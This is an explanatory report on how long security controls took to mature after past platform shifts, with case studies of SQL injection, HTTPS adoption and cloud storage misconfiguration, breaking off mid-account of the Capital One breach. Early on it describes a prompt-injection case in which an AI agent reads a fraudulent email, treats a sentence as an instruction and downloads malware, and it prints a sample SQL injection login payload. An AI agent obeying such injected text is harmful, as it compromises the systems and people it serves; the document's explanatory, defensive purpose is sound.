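# How long did security tooling take to catch up with past computing platform shifts?

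## What is a security lag, and how can it be measured?

Security lag is the time between when people adopt a new computing platform and when mature protection for it arrives. Since the early 1990s, people have moved much of their computing to the web, the cloud (computers rented over the internet), mobile phones and containers (software packages with everything a program needs to run). Writers usually say that security trailed each move by years, and many now expect the same of AI agents.

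TechRadar's *From cloud to Agentic AI* argues that "security lags behind" in every major technology shift, and that AI is following the same course faster. Its author works for Zscaler, which sells cloud security. Trent (2026), in *We Are Building AI Agents Faster Than We Can Secure Them*, also argues that the industry is repeating the security mistakes of the cloud at higher speed. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* compares today's agents to an operating system that its makers had to replace because they could not repair it. In The Star's *AI threat demands new approach to security designs* (2023), Jen Easterly, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says of the habit of selling flawed products and leaving customers to patch them, "We can't live in that world with AI."

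In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) compare the early internet with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. They conclude that the conditions for a "security deficit" like the internet's are present, but say they have not shown that MCP already has one.

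Claims that security tooling lagged behind a platform shift seldom include the two dates needed to measure the lag. Without those dates, nobody can check whether the lag was two years or twenty, or whether two writers who agree that cloud security lagged mean the same period.

### The terms

A platform shift occurs when much of the world's computing moves to a new base. The old base rarely disappears, and organisations often end up running several generations of technology side by side.

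Here, a security control is any technical measure or product that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as encryption, access rules or a scanner that looks for known flaws. NIST, the US standards institute, has a broader definition in its glossary entry *security control*. It counts any "safeguard or countermeasure" that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which includes guards and office procedures. Technical controls are the easiest to put a date on because they have release dates and sometimes usage figures.

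An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, accounts and other software, with little human intervention. A person might give it a goal, such as keeping a server running, and let it choose the steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national agencies, describes an agent that monitors an inbox, reads a fraudulent email, takes a sentence in it as an instruction and downloads malicious software. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The six agencies also say that security tooling for agents has gaps and that standards are immature, so the security lag for this platform has not ended.

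### Two starting dates and three markers of maturity

A security lag is the time from when people adopted a platform to when its security controls matured. It is hard to measure because both dates are hard to choose.

Adoption can be dated from a platform's public launch or from the point when half of the relevant people or organisations use it. The launch date is easy to look up (Amazon opened its cloud service in 2006, for instance), but almost nobody is exposed that day. The halfway date is closer to when weak security can do wide harm, but it is much harder to establish because someone must decide who the relevant people are and find a survey that counted them. For example, *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (Jardine, 2015) gives separate figures for internet users and email users, and in 2014 there were about 421 million more internet users.

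Maturity has three plausible markers:

- **Control available:** those who look for a working control can get one.
- **Safe by default:** new users get the control without doing anything.
- **Majority coverage:** the control protects more than half of actual use, old installations included.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, shows how widely these markers can differ. *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, a speech Easterly gave in February 2023, compared its use at three companies. Apple reported that 95% of iCloud users had it, compared with under 3% of Twitter users and about a quarter of Microsoft's business customers. All three companies offered the control, so all had matured by the first marker. Only Apple had reached majority coverage, which Easterly attributed to its decision to make the control the default. The three groups of users differ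 in other ways, and the companies supplied their own figures, but the gap of more than 90 points between Apple and Twitter would probably remain large even after correcting for these problems.

Suppose a hypothetical platform launches in 2000, and half of the relevant organisations use it by 2005. In 2007, a company starts selling a security control that works. In 2010, the platform's owner turns that control on for every new customer. Existing customers are slow to change their settings, so the control doesn't cover more than half of actual use until 2015.

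| Lag counted from | To control available (2007) | To safe by default (2010) | To majority coverage (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public launch (2000) | 7 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| Use by half (2005) | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |

The same history can therefore give a lag of anywhere from 2 to 15 years, so a writer can accurately cite a short lag to reassure readers or a long one to alarm them. Two different intervals both last 10 years, so readers can't tell from the number alone which one was measured. A lag can also be negative. If the control had gone on sale in 2003, it would have been available two years before half of the organisations were on the platform, though most of them might still have gone without it until 2015.

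### What market timelines and breach records can date

Most of the dates come from two kinds of evidence. The first is market timelines, which list product launches, published standards, the founding of security companies and their sale to larger firms. Investors often use these events because they are public and usually easy to date. *Investing in Wiz* (Wang, 2024) lists the 2006 launch of Amazon's cloud among security companies from Splunk (2003) through CrowdStrike (2011) to Wiz, a cloud security company (2019), though Wang writes in the same piece that Wiz started in 2020. Wang's employer, the investment firm a16z, was investing in Wiz at the time.

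A security company's founding date shows when somebody expected to sell protection, but little about how many customers had it. The lag also depends on which company you count to. Workbench's *The defining AI security company*, another investor's essay, counts about 14 years from Amazon's launch to Wiz, but it also names Dome9, which sold security for cloud servers and dates from 2010. Counting to Dome9 gives four years. The essay passes over the earlier firms because they were still working out what cloud security meant; Dome9 advertised a firewall, an idea from the age of office networks. That may well be right as business history, but it means the 14 years measure how long the market took to find its leading product, not how long customers went unprotected.

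Acquisitions are also a weak sign that security has caught up. Workbench lists seven purchases of AI security companies by larger firms, six of them within 56 days in the summer of 2025, but still expects that the company that will define the field does not exist yet. Standards can mislead even more. Bucknall and colleagues cite DNSSEC, a set of protocols that lets a computer verify the records that translate website names into network addresses. DNSSEC was introduced in 2005, and its adoption rate is still in single digits.

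Breach records instead show when harm occurred, which is closer to what people care about, but they depend heavily on who reports. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the latest edition of a yearly study, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, the most breaches in any of its 19 editions. Its data come from contributing organisations, so the record total might reflect more breaches or only more contributors. Easterly said in the same 2023 speech that many attacks, and perhaps most, go unreported.

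Breach counts also depend on how much people use the platform. In Jardine's example, a town of 1,000 people has 100 violent crimes a year, and a city of 100,000 has 1,000. The city has ten times as many crimes, but a resident's risk is 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 10 in the town. Breach counts should be divided by the number of users in the same way. If yearly breaches on a hypothetical platform rose from 100 to 300 while its number of users grew tenfold, the count would triple but the risk per user would fall by 70%.

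Jardine made more than thirty comparisons for the internet of 2008 to 2014 between raw counts of flaws, attacks and costs and the same counts divided by measures such as users, websites and data traffic. Security looked worse in the raw numbers every time. For some measures, including newly found vulnerabilities, the raw numbers showed a worsening trend while the divided numbers showed an improving one. Geer urged readers of *For Good Measure*, a column for computing professionals, to take up Jardine's paper and its point about denominators. Jardine acknowledges that the data are partial, that private companies hold most of them, and that nobody knows how representative they are. Jardine also notes that a cynic might suspect the collectors, most of which are for-profit companies, of choosing the gloomier presentation to help sales, but admits to having no proof.

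Measuring a security lag requires a narrower denominator than Jardine's, because the total number of internet users is a poor guide to container use. A falling breach rate also does not show which security control caused the decline, or whether any did, since attackers may have moved to easier targets.

Neither kind of evidence gives the date of majority coverage, which requires counting protected use directly. Such counts are rare, and Easterly found login figures hard to obtain beyond the few companies that published them. The best-known exception is HTTPS, the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues the certificates websites need for HTTPS, reported in *2016 in review* (2017) that the share of pages Firefox loaded over HTTPS rose from about 39% to about 49% during 2016. Threatpost, a security news site, reported that the share had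 passed half on a single day in October 2016, but that the two-week average did so only about three months later.

That difference is trivial, but changing what is counted matters much more. Bucknall and colleagues note that in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all. Most page loads already used HTTPS because people spend much of their time on a few large sites. Page loads are the better measure because majority coverage concerns actual use, but counting websites would give a later date.

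### Third-party tools and built-in protection

A control's date also depends on its supplier. A separate company may sell a control to the platform's users years before or after the platform's maker includes one in the platform.

Personal computers, for example, got their first antivirus products around 1987, according to Schulze and Silomon's *Revisiting Past Cyber Security Recommendations*, a history of security controls since the 1960s. Protection inside the operating system took much longer to reach ordinary users. Windows 95 let any program do anything to any file, and according to Second Thoughts, Microsoft's remedy was a separate system, Windows NT, whose descendants became mainstream only with Windows XP in the 2000s. Antivirus software and operating system protection do different jobs, but dating "PC security" from the first antivirus products puts it well over a decade earlier than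 dating it from mainstream operating system protection.

A platform's built-in security controls can also arrive before separate products do. Drata (2026) recounts that Amazon shipped its own security features for its cloud, but that security departments wanted a product that worked across every provider's cloud, and other firms had to build it. Drata sells compliance software and so has an interest in that conclusion, but its account does show why a built-in control need not end demand for a separate one.

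A third-party product can satisfy "control available" on the day it goes on sale. It can rarely make a platform safe by default, because somebody has to choose, buy and install it, so the safe-by-default date will nearly always be the date of a built-in control. For AI agents, third-party and built-in protections already compete. *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, October 2026) reports that industry executives think businesses can no longer assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards will be enough. The executives work for firms that sell security products and services.

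### Why maturity cannot mean an end to breaches

None of the platforms would count as mature under the simpler test of whether breaches on them have stopped, and every lag would still be open. Easterly, in a speech that demanded far safer products, acknowledged that nobody can prevent all software vulnerabilities. Schulze and Silomon describe how the profession came to a similar view. In the 1970s, researchers hoped to build operating systems with mathematically provable security. By the end of the 2000s, some practitioners had decided that full security was out of reach, and the rule "assume breach" gained ground, which means planning for an attacker who is already inside.

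A breach doesn't show that a control was missing. Schulze and Silomon find that most breaches come from elementary failures that have had remedies for decades, such as unchanged default passwords or accounts with more access than they need. Their oldest case is time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once. It appeared at MIT in 1961, and the user password came in the same year to keep their accounts apart, so the lag between the invention and an available control was less than a year. In 1970 a report by Willis Ware for the US Department of Defense recommended giving users different levels of privilege. But in 2023 US government security teams listed poor separation between ordinary users and administrators among the ten most common misconfigurations, which are weaknesses caused by how a customer has set up a system.

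## How long did web security take?

*The State of https Adoption on the Web* dates the web's public opening to 6 August 1991, when Tim Berners-Lee posted a description of the project and invited readers to try it. The date when half the population was online depends on which population is counted. About half of American adults were online by 2000, according to Pew Research Center surveys, but the world's population reached that point in about 2018, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The lags below are measured from 1991 and from 2000 because most people with something to lose online in the web's first decade lived in countries that adopted it early. Counting from 2018 would make many web controls seem to predate widespread use of the web.

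Two controls have histories long enough to follow from start to finish. One stops attackers from sending their own commands to a website's database, and the other encrypts pages on their way to the reader.

### How SQL injection works, and the query that stops it

Many websites keep their accounts, orders and articles in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. In a SQL injection attack, the database runs text that a visitor typed into the site as part of a command. A simple login page might build this query from what a visitor enters:

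```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'anna' AND password = 'tulip'
```

The site's code supplies everything except the name and the password. If both match, the database returns Anna's record. Now suppose an attacker enters `anna' --` as the name and `x` as the password. The code pastes the text in as before:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'anna' --' AND password = 'x'
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the name early, and SQL treats whatever follows two hyphens as a comment. So the database never checks the password, and the site logs the attacker in as Anna. The attacker could enter other text to copy the whole table or change it.

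A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, has placeholders where the visitor's text would go:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The site sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can't alter the command. The database looks for a user whose name is literally `anna' --` and finds none.

Oftendal and Baars wrote *SQL Injection Isn't Dead Yet* for OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. They point out that login queries as naive as this one are now uncommon, partly because sites no longer store passwords as plain text and partly because testers find the flaw quickly. The dangerous text can also arrive by less obvious routes, such as the headers a browser sends or the data embedded in a photograph.

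### From *Phrack* to safe defaults

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), published in the online hacker magazine *Phrack* on 25 December 1998, gave the first public description of SQL injection. It showed how a website's visitors could add their own commands to queries sent to a Microsoft database. One of Microsoft's page formats already blocked attacks that relied on quotation marks by doubling each mark, but numbers need no quotation marks, so a search by phone number was still open to attack. A firewall around the database didn't help either, because the attacker's command travelled over the website's own authorised connection. When a colleague of rain.forest.puppy reported this to Microsoft, the company replied that it was not a problem.

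The same article suggested doubling the quotation marks and checking that numeric input was really numeric, but said it was "best of all" to keep raw SQL out of web applications and pass the visitor's input as parameters. Java's standard database library had offered prepared statements, which do this, since 1997, so programmers had a way to prevent the attack before the public had heard of it. In 2001, Litchfield's *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages* still called the flaw "all too common" and blamed programmers' ignorance of it.

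OWASP published its first Top 10, a list of the most serious risks to web applications, in 2003 and ranked injection sixth. Injection rose to first in the 2010 edition and stayed there in 2013 and 2017.

By then criminals had automated the attack. eWeek (2009) reported that IBM's security researchers saw about 5,000 SQL injection events a day in May 2008 and 600,000 a day in the summer of 2009. The attackers used tools that searched for any vulnerable site and inserted code that sent its visitors to malicious software. SQL injection was also used in the breach at Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor. Jardine recommends dividing by the number of users, but that would barely reduce the increase, because the web did not grow 120-fold in a year. However, IBM's researchers also found that the number of SQL injection vulnerabilities had fallen in the first half of 2009. The turning point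 would therefore fall in a different year depending on whether one counts attacks or vulnerabilities.

Companies that could not quickly repair their code could put a web application firewall in front of it to block incoming requests that resembled known attacks. ModSecurity, a free web application firewall, appeared in 2002. Because these firewalls check how a request is worded, an attacker may get past them by rewording the attack. The flaw also remains in the code.

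The payment card companies helped create a market for these firewalls. Their joint security standard, PCI DSS, dates from 2004, and from mid-2008 it required the businesses it covered to either have their public web applications reviewed for flaws or install such a firewall. As Chavarría notes in *OWASP Top 10 2025 wants a word with your supply chain*, the standard also refers to OWASP's list. That reference gave the voluntary list some commercial force.

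Web frameworks, which supply ready-made parts for building sites, probably did more to change programmers' habits. Many include a library that writes the SQL, normally with parameters, so the programmer can ask for users named Anna in an ordinary programming language. Django, a framework for the Python language, has worked this way since its first release in 2005. PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, took longer. One old set of database functions, which didn't support parameters, remained in PHP until version 7 removed it in December 2015.

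Those two dates give a generous range for "safe by default", because nothing in either language stops programmers from pasting a visitor's text into a query by hand.

### Is SQL injection rare now?

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dates the peak of SQL injection attacks to around 2010, when few of the sites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk. Its author, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, writes that a decade of breaches has since led to better defaults and that SQL injection is "now rarely seen in websites".

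OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) supports this, describing SQL injection as low in frequency and high in impact, based on data from more than 2.8 million applications. The wider injection category also fell from third place in 2021 to fifth. That is weaker evidence, because a category can drop when others get worse, and because this one includes cross-site scripting, a much more frequent attack that runs an attacker's code in other visitors' browsers.

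MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) seems to be evidence against this. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software flaws, ranked SQL injection second, up from third a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025) reports that the ranking drew on 39,080 published vulnerabilities. Oftendal and Baars similarly report that SQL injection made up 2,159 of the 29,065 vulnerabilities published in 2023, or about 7%.

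OWASP measures the share of tested applications that have a given weakness, while MITRE combines the number of published vulnerabilities of each type with their average severity. Most of those vulnerabilities are in products that many customers install, such as add-ons for the publishing software WordPress. MITRE's count seldom includes flaws in a company's own website, and it counts a flaw in an obscure add-on as much as one in a popular product. SQL injection can therefore become rare on websites and still stay near the top of MITRE's list.

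Attackers also seem to exploit SQL injection less often than its rank suggests. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* ranks weaknesses by the vulnerabilities attackers are known to have used, and SQL injection is not in the top ten. MITRE's main list links it to four such vulnerabilities, compared with 20 for command injection, a related attack on the server's operating system. MITRE cautions that some kinds of exploitation are hard to detect, so these counts may be too low.

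*CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a review CISA published in August 2026 lists injection among a few avoidable coding errors behind a disproportionate share of attacks. "Injection" there covers more than SQL injection, so the review doesn't contradict the NCSC.

Even a rare flaw can do great harm in a product that many organisations use. In 2023 criminals used a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer product, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. SC Media's *CISA adds Metabase, Windows and Cisco Secure Firewall flaws to exploited vulnerabilities* (August 2026) described an attack on Metabase, a data analysis tool, in which attackers could gain administrator access without logging in and take sensitive data. Metabase patched its cloud customers' copies automatically, but customers who ran their own copies had to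 install the patch themselves.

Programmers still build SQL commands the old way, by joining pieces of text. In *Large-Scale Analysis of GitHub and CVEs to Determine Prevalence of SQL Concatenations*, Dennis, Dehaan and colleagues examined 4.8 million files from 944,316 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They classified 91% of the PHP files, 56% of the C# files and 42% of the Java files as doing this. These figures overstate the danger to the web as a whole. Joining text is harmless if none of it comes from a visitor, and the researchers searched for files that call the database directly, so they would have missed much of the code that leaves SQL to a framework.

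A placeholder in a parameterized query can stand for a value, such as a person's name, but not for the name of a column or table. A site that lets visitors choose how to sort a list therefore often has to insert the column name as text, and it needs to check that name against a list of permitted ones. Dennis and colleagues estimate that about 23% of web applications may be open to attack this way. Yet such attacks accounted for only 153 of the 1,775 SQL injection reports published in 2022. Parameters would presumably have prevented most of the rest.

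SQL injection can therefore fairly be called rare on ordinary websites, but it is still among the most common kinds of newly reported flaws in software products.

### What HTTPS protects

HTTPS secures the connection between a browser and a website. The site first presents a certificate, a file from an organisation that browsers trust, confirming that the site controls its address. The browser and the site then agree on secret keys and encrypt what they send each other. Somebody in between, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, cannot read the page, alter it or pose as the site, but can often see which site the person is visiting.

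HTTPS doesn't protect a site from flaws in its own code. If a login page is vulnerable to SQL injection, an attacker can still exploit it by entering `anna' --` over an encrypted connection. Sites need both HTTPS and defenses against such flaws, and the two matured at different times.

Netscape, which made the leading browser of the time, released its encryption protocol, SSL, in 1995. The engineers who maintain the internet's standards published a specification for HTTPS in May 2000. Any site could in principle have used HTTPS after that, but uptake was slow. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson et al., 2018) attributes this to HTTPS being optional rather than the default. Each site's operator had to learn that it existed, decide that it was worth the trouble, get a certificate, set up the server correctly, and renew the certificate before it expired. Shop owners who took card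 numbers online had a reason to do all this, but people who blogged as a hobby had little reason to.

Even large sites were slow to make HTTPS the default. Google did so for Gmail only in January 2010. Many other sites followed after the public learned how widely governments and network companies were reading or altering web traffic.

### Measuring HTTPS in Chrome and Firefox

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) is the most careful count of the period. The team worked mainly at Google and Mozilla, so it could use anonymous reports from the browsers. By February 2017, most desktop browsing in both Chrome and Firefox used HTTPS, but the size of the majority depended on the metric.

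Their main metric counts each page that finishes loading. A second also counts moves within a page, such as when a Facebook user opens a friend's profile and the address changes without a new page loading. An hour on Facebook may count once by the first metric and many times by the second. A third measures how long each page is in front of the user. The table shows the share of Chrome browsing that used HTTPS in three countries, by each metric, in the week ending 6 February 2017.

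| Country and system | Pages loaded | Pages loaded, plus moves within pages | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Windows | 63% | 77% | 76% |
| United States, Android | 57% | 63% | 55% |
| Germany, Windows | 56% | 71% | 68% |
| Germany, Android | 52% | 58% | 48% |
| Japan, Windows | 36% | 55% | 52% |
| Japan, Android | 26% | 32% | 24% |

Japanese Windows users had reached majority HTTPS coverage by the second metric but were well short of it by the first. The second metric gives higher figures because the sites that change content within a page tend to be large and well engineered, and most such sites had adopted HTTPS. Felt and colleagues suspect that Android lagged because phone owners use Facebook and Google Search through apps, so smaller sites make up a larger share of their browser use.

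The share of page loads that are encrypted also depends on how people browse. Suppose two people each run one search over HTTPS and read the same nine unencrypted results. The first opens each result in a new tab, so one page load in ten is encrypted. The second goes back to the search page after each result, which loads it again, so about half of the page loads are encrypted.

Firefox also recorded every request a page makes for images, scripts and other parts. This metric is the furthest from what people experience, because a single page can make hundreds of requests. Chrome's sample included everyone who had not opted out of reporting, while the sample for the standard version of Firefox included only the 0.7% of users who had opted in.

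HTTPS adoption was lower when measured by data volume or by number of websites. On one Japanese network link, the HTTPS share of web traffic rose from around 20% in January 2014 to about 40% three years later. Among roughly a million websites, 40% supported HTTPS in February 2017, but 10% sent visitors to it automatically. Mirian and colleagues scanned a similar list that August and found HTTPS on 60% of the 10,000 most popular sites and 45% of the others.

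HTTPS use has risen a great deal since then. Kerschbaumer and colleagues at Mozilla studied more than 140 million Firefox users from 7 January to 3 February 2025. About 92% of page loads used HTTPS, including 1.7% that began as plain HTTP and were automatically upgraded. Another 5.5% went to local network addresses, such as a home router's settings page, which normally cannot get a trusted certificate. Only 2.4% were unencrypted loads from the public web. Excluding local addresses, about 97% of page loads used HTTPS.

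The HTTPS share in an older Firefox series, which undercounts HTTPS, rose from under 30% in 2014 to over 80% by the end of 2024. National differences remain large: the share was 98% in Denmark and 51% in Sudan, the lowest of the countries listed.

### What moved the curve

The HTTPS share of Firefox page loads roughly doubled between 2016 and 2019, though the technology had already been available for two decades. Three changes around that time made HTTPS cheaper to adopt or put sites without it at a disadvantage.

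The first was a free certificate. Commercial certificates could cost hundreds of dollars a year, and somebody had to install and renew them. Let's Encrypt began issuing free ones to the public in December 2015, with software to automate the work, and had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth of HTTPS among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms that added HTTPS for their customers. Consistent with this, Mirian and colleagues found that HTTPS use was correlated with certificate cost and the choice of hosting company, but hardly at all with a site's age. These correlations suggest, but don't prove, that old sites were not especially resistant to change once their hosts made it easy.

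Browser makers also pushed sites to adopt HTTPS. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to enter passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages. They also reserved some new features for HTTPS sites, and Google's search engine had given such sites a small ranking advantage since 2014. The warnings came too late to explain HTTPS reaching half of page loads, except through sites that prepared for them after Google announced its plans in September 2016. They may well have contributed to the later rise.

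The third was a US federal mandate in June 2015, when the White House budget office told agencies to move their public websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016. Its direct effect on the overall share of page loads using HTTPS must have been small, because government sites receive a small part of the world's web traffic. But it showed that a large organisation with many old systems could set a deadline for the change.

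Kerschbaumer and colleagues do not try to separate the effects of these measures, and nobody else has done so. A few popular sites also had a large effect on HTTPS use, because each site that switched to HTTPS by default protected all its visitors at once. Among 100 leading sites outside Google, the number that used HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 in the year to February 2017.

Asking users to protect themselves achieved far less. Firefox offers a setting that warns before loading any unencrypted page. About two million people have turned it on, and about a third of them turned it off again. Mozilla has since built a less strict version that tries HTTPS first and falls back to HTTP if that fails. It became the default for private browsing in 2021, and Mozilla planned to extend it to all browsing in early 2025.

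### The lag under each marker

The table below counts in whole calendar years. The ranges reflect uncertainty about when each control met the marker.

| Control and marker | Date reached | Lag from public launch (1991) | Lag from use by half of US adults (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised queries: control available | 1997–1998 | 6–7 years | 2–3 years early |
| Parameterised queries: safe by default | 2005–2015 | 14–24 years | 5–15 years |
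| Parameterised queries: majority coverage | 2010–2025 | 19–34 years | 10–25 years |
| HTTPS: control available | 1995–2000 | 4–9 years | 0–5 years early |
| HTTPS: safe by default | 2021–2025 | 30–34 years | 21–25 years |
| HTTPS: majority coverage | 2016–2017 | 25–26 years | 16–17 years |

Majority coverage for parameterised queries is the least certain entry, because nobody has counted what share of the web's database queries use them. The range starts at the NCSC's date for the peak of SQL injection, when few sites were protected, and ends in 2025, when the NCSC said the flaw had become rare on websites. The HTTPS date is based on page loads in Firefox.

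Most page loads used HTTPS while browsers still tried plain HTTP first. A few very large sites carried so much of the traffic that their decisions to adopt HTTPS could protect most page loads. Large sites can't make database queries safe for everyone else in the same way, because programmers on each site have to write them safely or use a framework that does it for them.

Both delays happened after the technology had been invented. Parameterised queries were available at least 12 years before SQL injection attacks peaked, and browsers could encrypt pages more than 20 years before half of the pages people loaded were encrypted.

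## How long did cloud security take?

A company with a website in the 1990s usually had to protect the whole server as well as the site's code. Cloud computing let it rent the server from a provider, which took over part of the protection and left the rest to the customer. Many of the best-known cloud breaches happened in the customer's part.

### Who protects what

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened its storage service, S3, on 14 March 2006. Customers keep files in "buckets" and reach them over the internet. Storage cost 15 cents per gigabyte a month, with no minimum fee, according to Amazon's *S3 Provides Application Programming Interface for Highly Scalable Reliable, Low-Latency Storage* (2006). EC2, which rents out whole computers, followed as a trial on 24 August. AWS (2006) promised customers new servers within minutes and charged them only for the capacity they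 used.

Cloud providers and their customers divide security work under the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software that isolates customers from one another. The customer decides who can log in, what each person or program can do and which files are public, and secures its own software.

This split made misconfiguration the typical cloud failure. If a hospital employee makes a bucket of scans public so that a colleague can download one, Amazon's machines work as designed and send the scans to anyone who requests them. Amazon can't forbid the setting, because other customers use public buckets to publish images on their websites.

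Malhotra and Massimi, in *Cloud security evolution*, write that customers often misjudge where the provider's duties end, or assume that it handles critical tasks by default. Both work for IBM, which sells services to help customers with these problems. They also quote a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 99% of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault. The figure is a prediction rather than a count of actual failures, and it doesn't address how much blame a provider deserves for offering a setting that is easy to get wrong.

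Software flaws may now rival misconfiguration as a cause of cloud incidents. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) cites a Google Cloud estimate that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, also found that the median number of serious vulnerabilities per cloud service rose from 4 in February 2026 to 16 in November. It attributes the increase to AI models that are good at finding flaws. Customers are usually responsible for fixing such flaws on the servers they rent, too.

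### When did organisations move to the cloud?

The cloud's launch date is 2006, but the date when half of organisations used it depends on which ones are counted. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they pay for cloud services. About 19% did in 2014 and 45% in 2023, so firms as a whole took more than 17 years to reach half. Among firms with 250 or more employees, the share rose from about 35% in 2014 to 56% in 2018. If growth was steady, they reached half near the start of 2017.

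Industry surveys suggest much earlier dates for cloud adoption. RightScale, which sold software for managing clouds, reported in 2014 that 87% of the organisations it surveyed used a public cloud. Its respondents were technical professionals, who were probably more likely than most to work at organisations that already used the cloud. Eurostat counts a firm as a cloud user even if it only pays for online email, so firms probably took up rented servers and storage later than Eurostat's figures imply.

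The lags below are measured from 2006 and from 2017, the halfway point for large firms. The second date is based on large firms because they tend to hold the most personal data. Measuring from the halfway point for all firms would make most of Amazon's controls look early.

### Logins, permissions and logs

At first, colleagues who managed the same Amazon account often shared its password or access keys. On 2 September 2010, AWS (2010) announced a trial of Identity and Access Management (IAM), which gave each person a separate login with its own permissions. The full service followed in May 2011, according to AWS's *Happy 10th Birthday* (2021). In June 2012 Amazon extended IAM so that software on a rented server could obtain temporary credentials automatically, and programmers no longer had to store a permanent key there.

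Many customers still use permanent keys. Datadog's 2026 edition found that 30% of AWS users with an active key had one older than three years, up from 20% in 2023. But organisations have improved how their staff log in, with 63% now using only a central sign-on system for Amazon's web console, up from 55% in 2024. The keys may be ageing partly because of this progress, since old keys make up a larger share when organisations create fewer new ones.

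Logging of account activity came next. AWS (2013) introduced CloudTrail, a log of the commands given to an account, on 13 November 2013, but customers had to turn it on. On 14 August 2017, AWS (2017) made the past seven days of activity visible to every customer without any setup. The change covered existing accounts as well as new ones, so basic logging became safe by default and reached majority coverage on the same day. Seven days is short compared with the almost four months that Capital One, a US bank, took to discover its 2019 breach.

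### Storage that anyone could read

Customers exposed private data in S3 for years, even though new buckets "are (and always have been) private", according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*. By that account, the safe default arrived with no lag, but customers exposed data because they could open a bucket in several ways and often did so by mistake. They could attach an access list to the bucket or a single file, or write a policy covering the whole bucket.

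Outsiders can measure the problem by guessing bucket names and checking which buckets respond. The security company Rapid7 did this in 2013, using company names, website addresses and dictionary words. It found 12,328 buckets and could list the contents of 1,951 of them, about one in six. Those buckets held more than 126 billion files. Some were public on purpose, but a sample of about 40,000 files included sales records, source code and personal data.

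In 2021 researchers at Stanford University guessed bucket names more effectively by training a program on real ones. They concluded that earlier scans had understated the problem because they tried mostly simple names, and that vulnerable configurations were still increasing.

Amazon's main remedy was Block Public Access, a group of four settings. AWS (2018) announced it for its Chinese regions on 15 November 2018, and AWSInsider (2018) reported the general launch the same week, describing it as a response to a "rash of data leaks". One setting blocks any new access list that would make data public, and another ignores existing public lists. The other two do much the same for policies. An administrator can apply all four to a whole account, and nobody can then undo them for a single bucket.

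From the start, Amazon turned the switch on automatically for new buckets that customers created by hand in its web console. It began doing the same for buckets created by programs in April 2023, and the change had reached every region by 27 April, according to AWS's *Heads-Up*. The delay of more than four years mattered because large organisations commonly create their storage with programs. Since 26 November 2025, customers have also been able to apply the block to all of an organisation's accounts with a single policy, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025).

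Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) instead examined the settings of thousands of Datadog customers, so its data included private buckets that no outsider would find. The block covered 79% of their S3 buckets in 2024, up from 73% a year earlier. About 1.5% of buckets were effectively public in both years. This is far below Rapid7's one in six, but the difference doesn't measure how much security improved, because Rapid7 counted only buckets with guessable names, while Datadog counted every bucket at companies that already pay for monitoring.

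The share of public buckets hardly changed while the block spread to another 6% of buckets. One likely reason is that customers first protected buckets that were already private, while many of the remaining public ones are either public on purpose or old. The 2023 default doesn't apply to buckets created earlier. Tafani-Dereeper (2025) reports in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that adoption of such blocks is now levelling off.

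Microsoft's cloud, Azure, changed faster. Microsoft began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023, and Datadog found that the share of Azure storage open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6% within about a year. Datadog credits secure defaults for much of the progress on both clouds.

### The Capital One breach

Capital One rented servers and storage from Amazon. In March 2019 a former Amazon engineer used them to copy the personal data of about 106 million people. The attack had four steps:

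1. Capital One ran a web application firewall on a rented server. A misconfiguration let outsiders use the firewall to send requests to internal addresses that they couldn't reach themselves. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery.
2. The intruder used it to contact the metadata service, the part of EC2 that gives temporary credentials to programs on a server.
3. The request came from the firewall's own server, so the metadata service returned the firewall's credentials.
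4. Those credentials carried too many permissions. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that the firewall could list and read the files in any bucket, and the intruder downloaded them.

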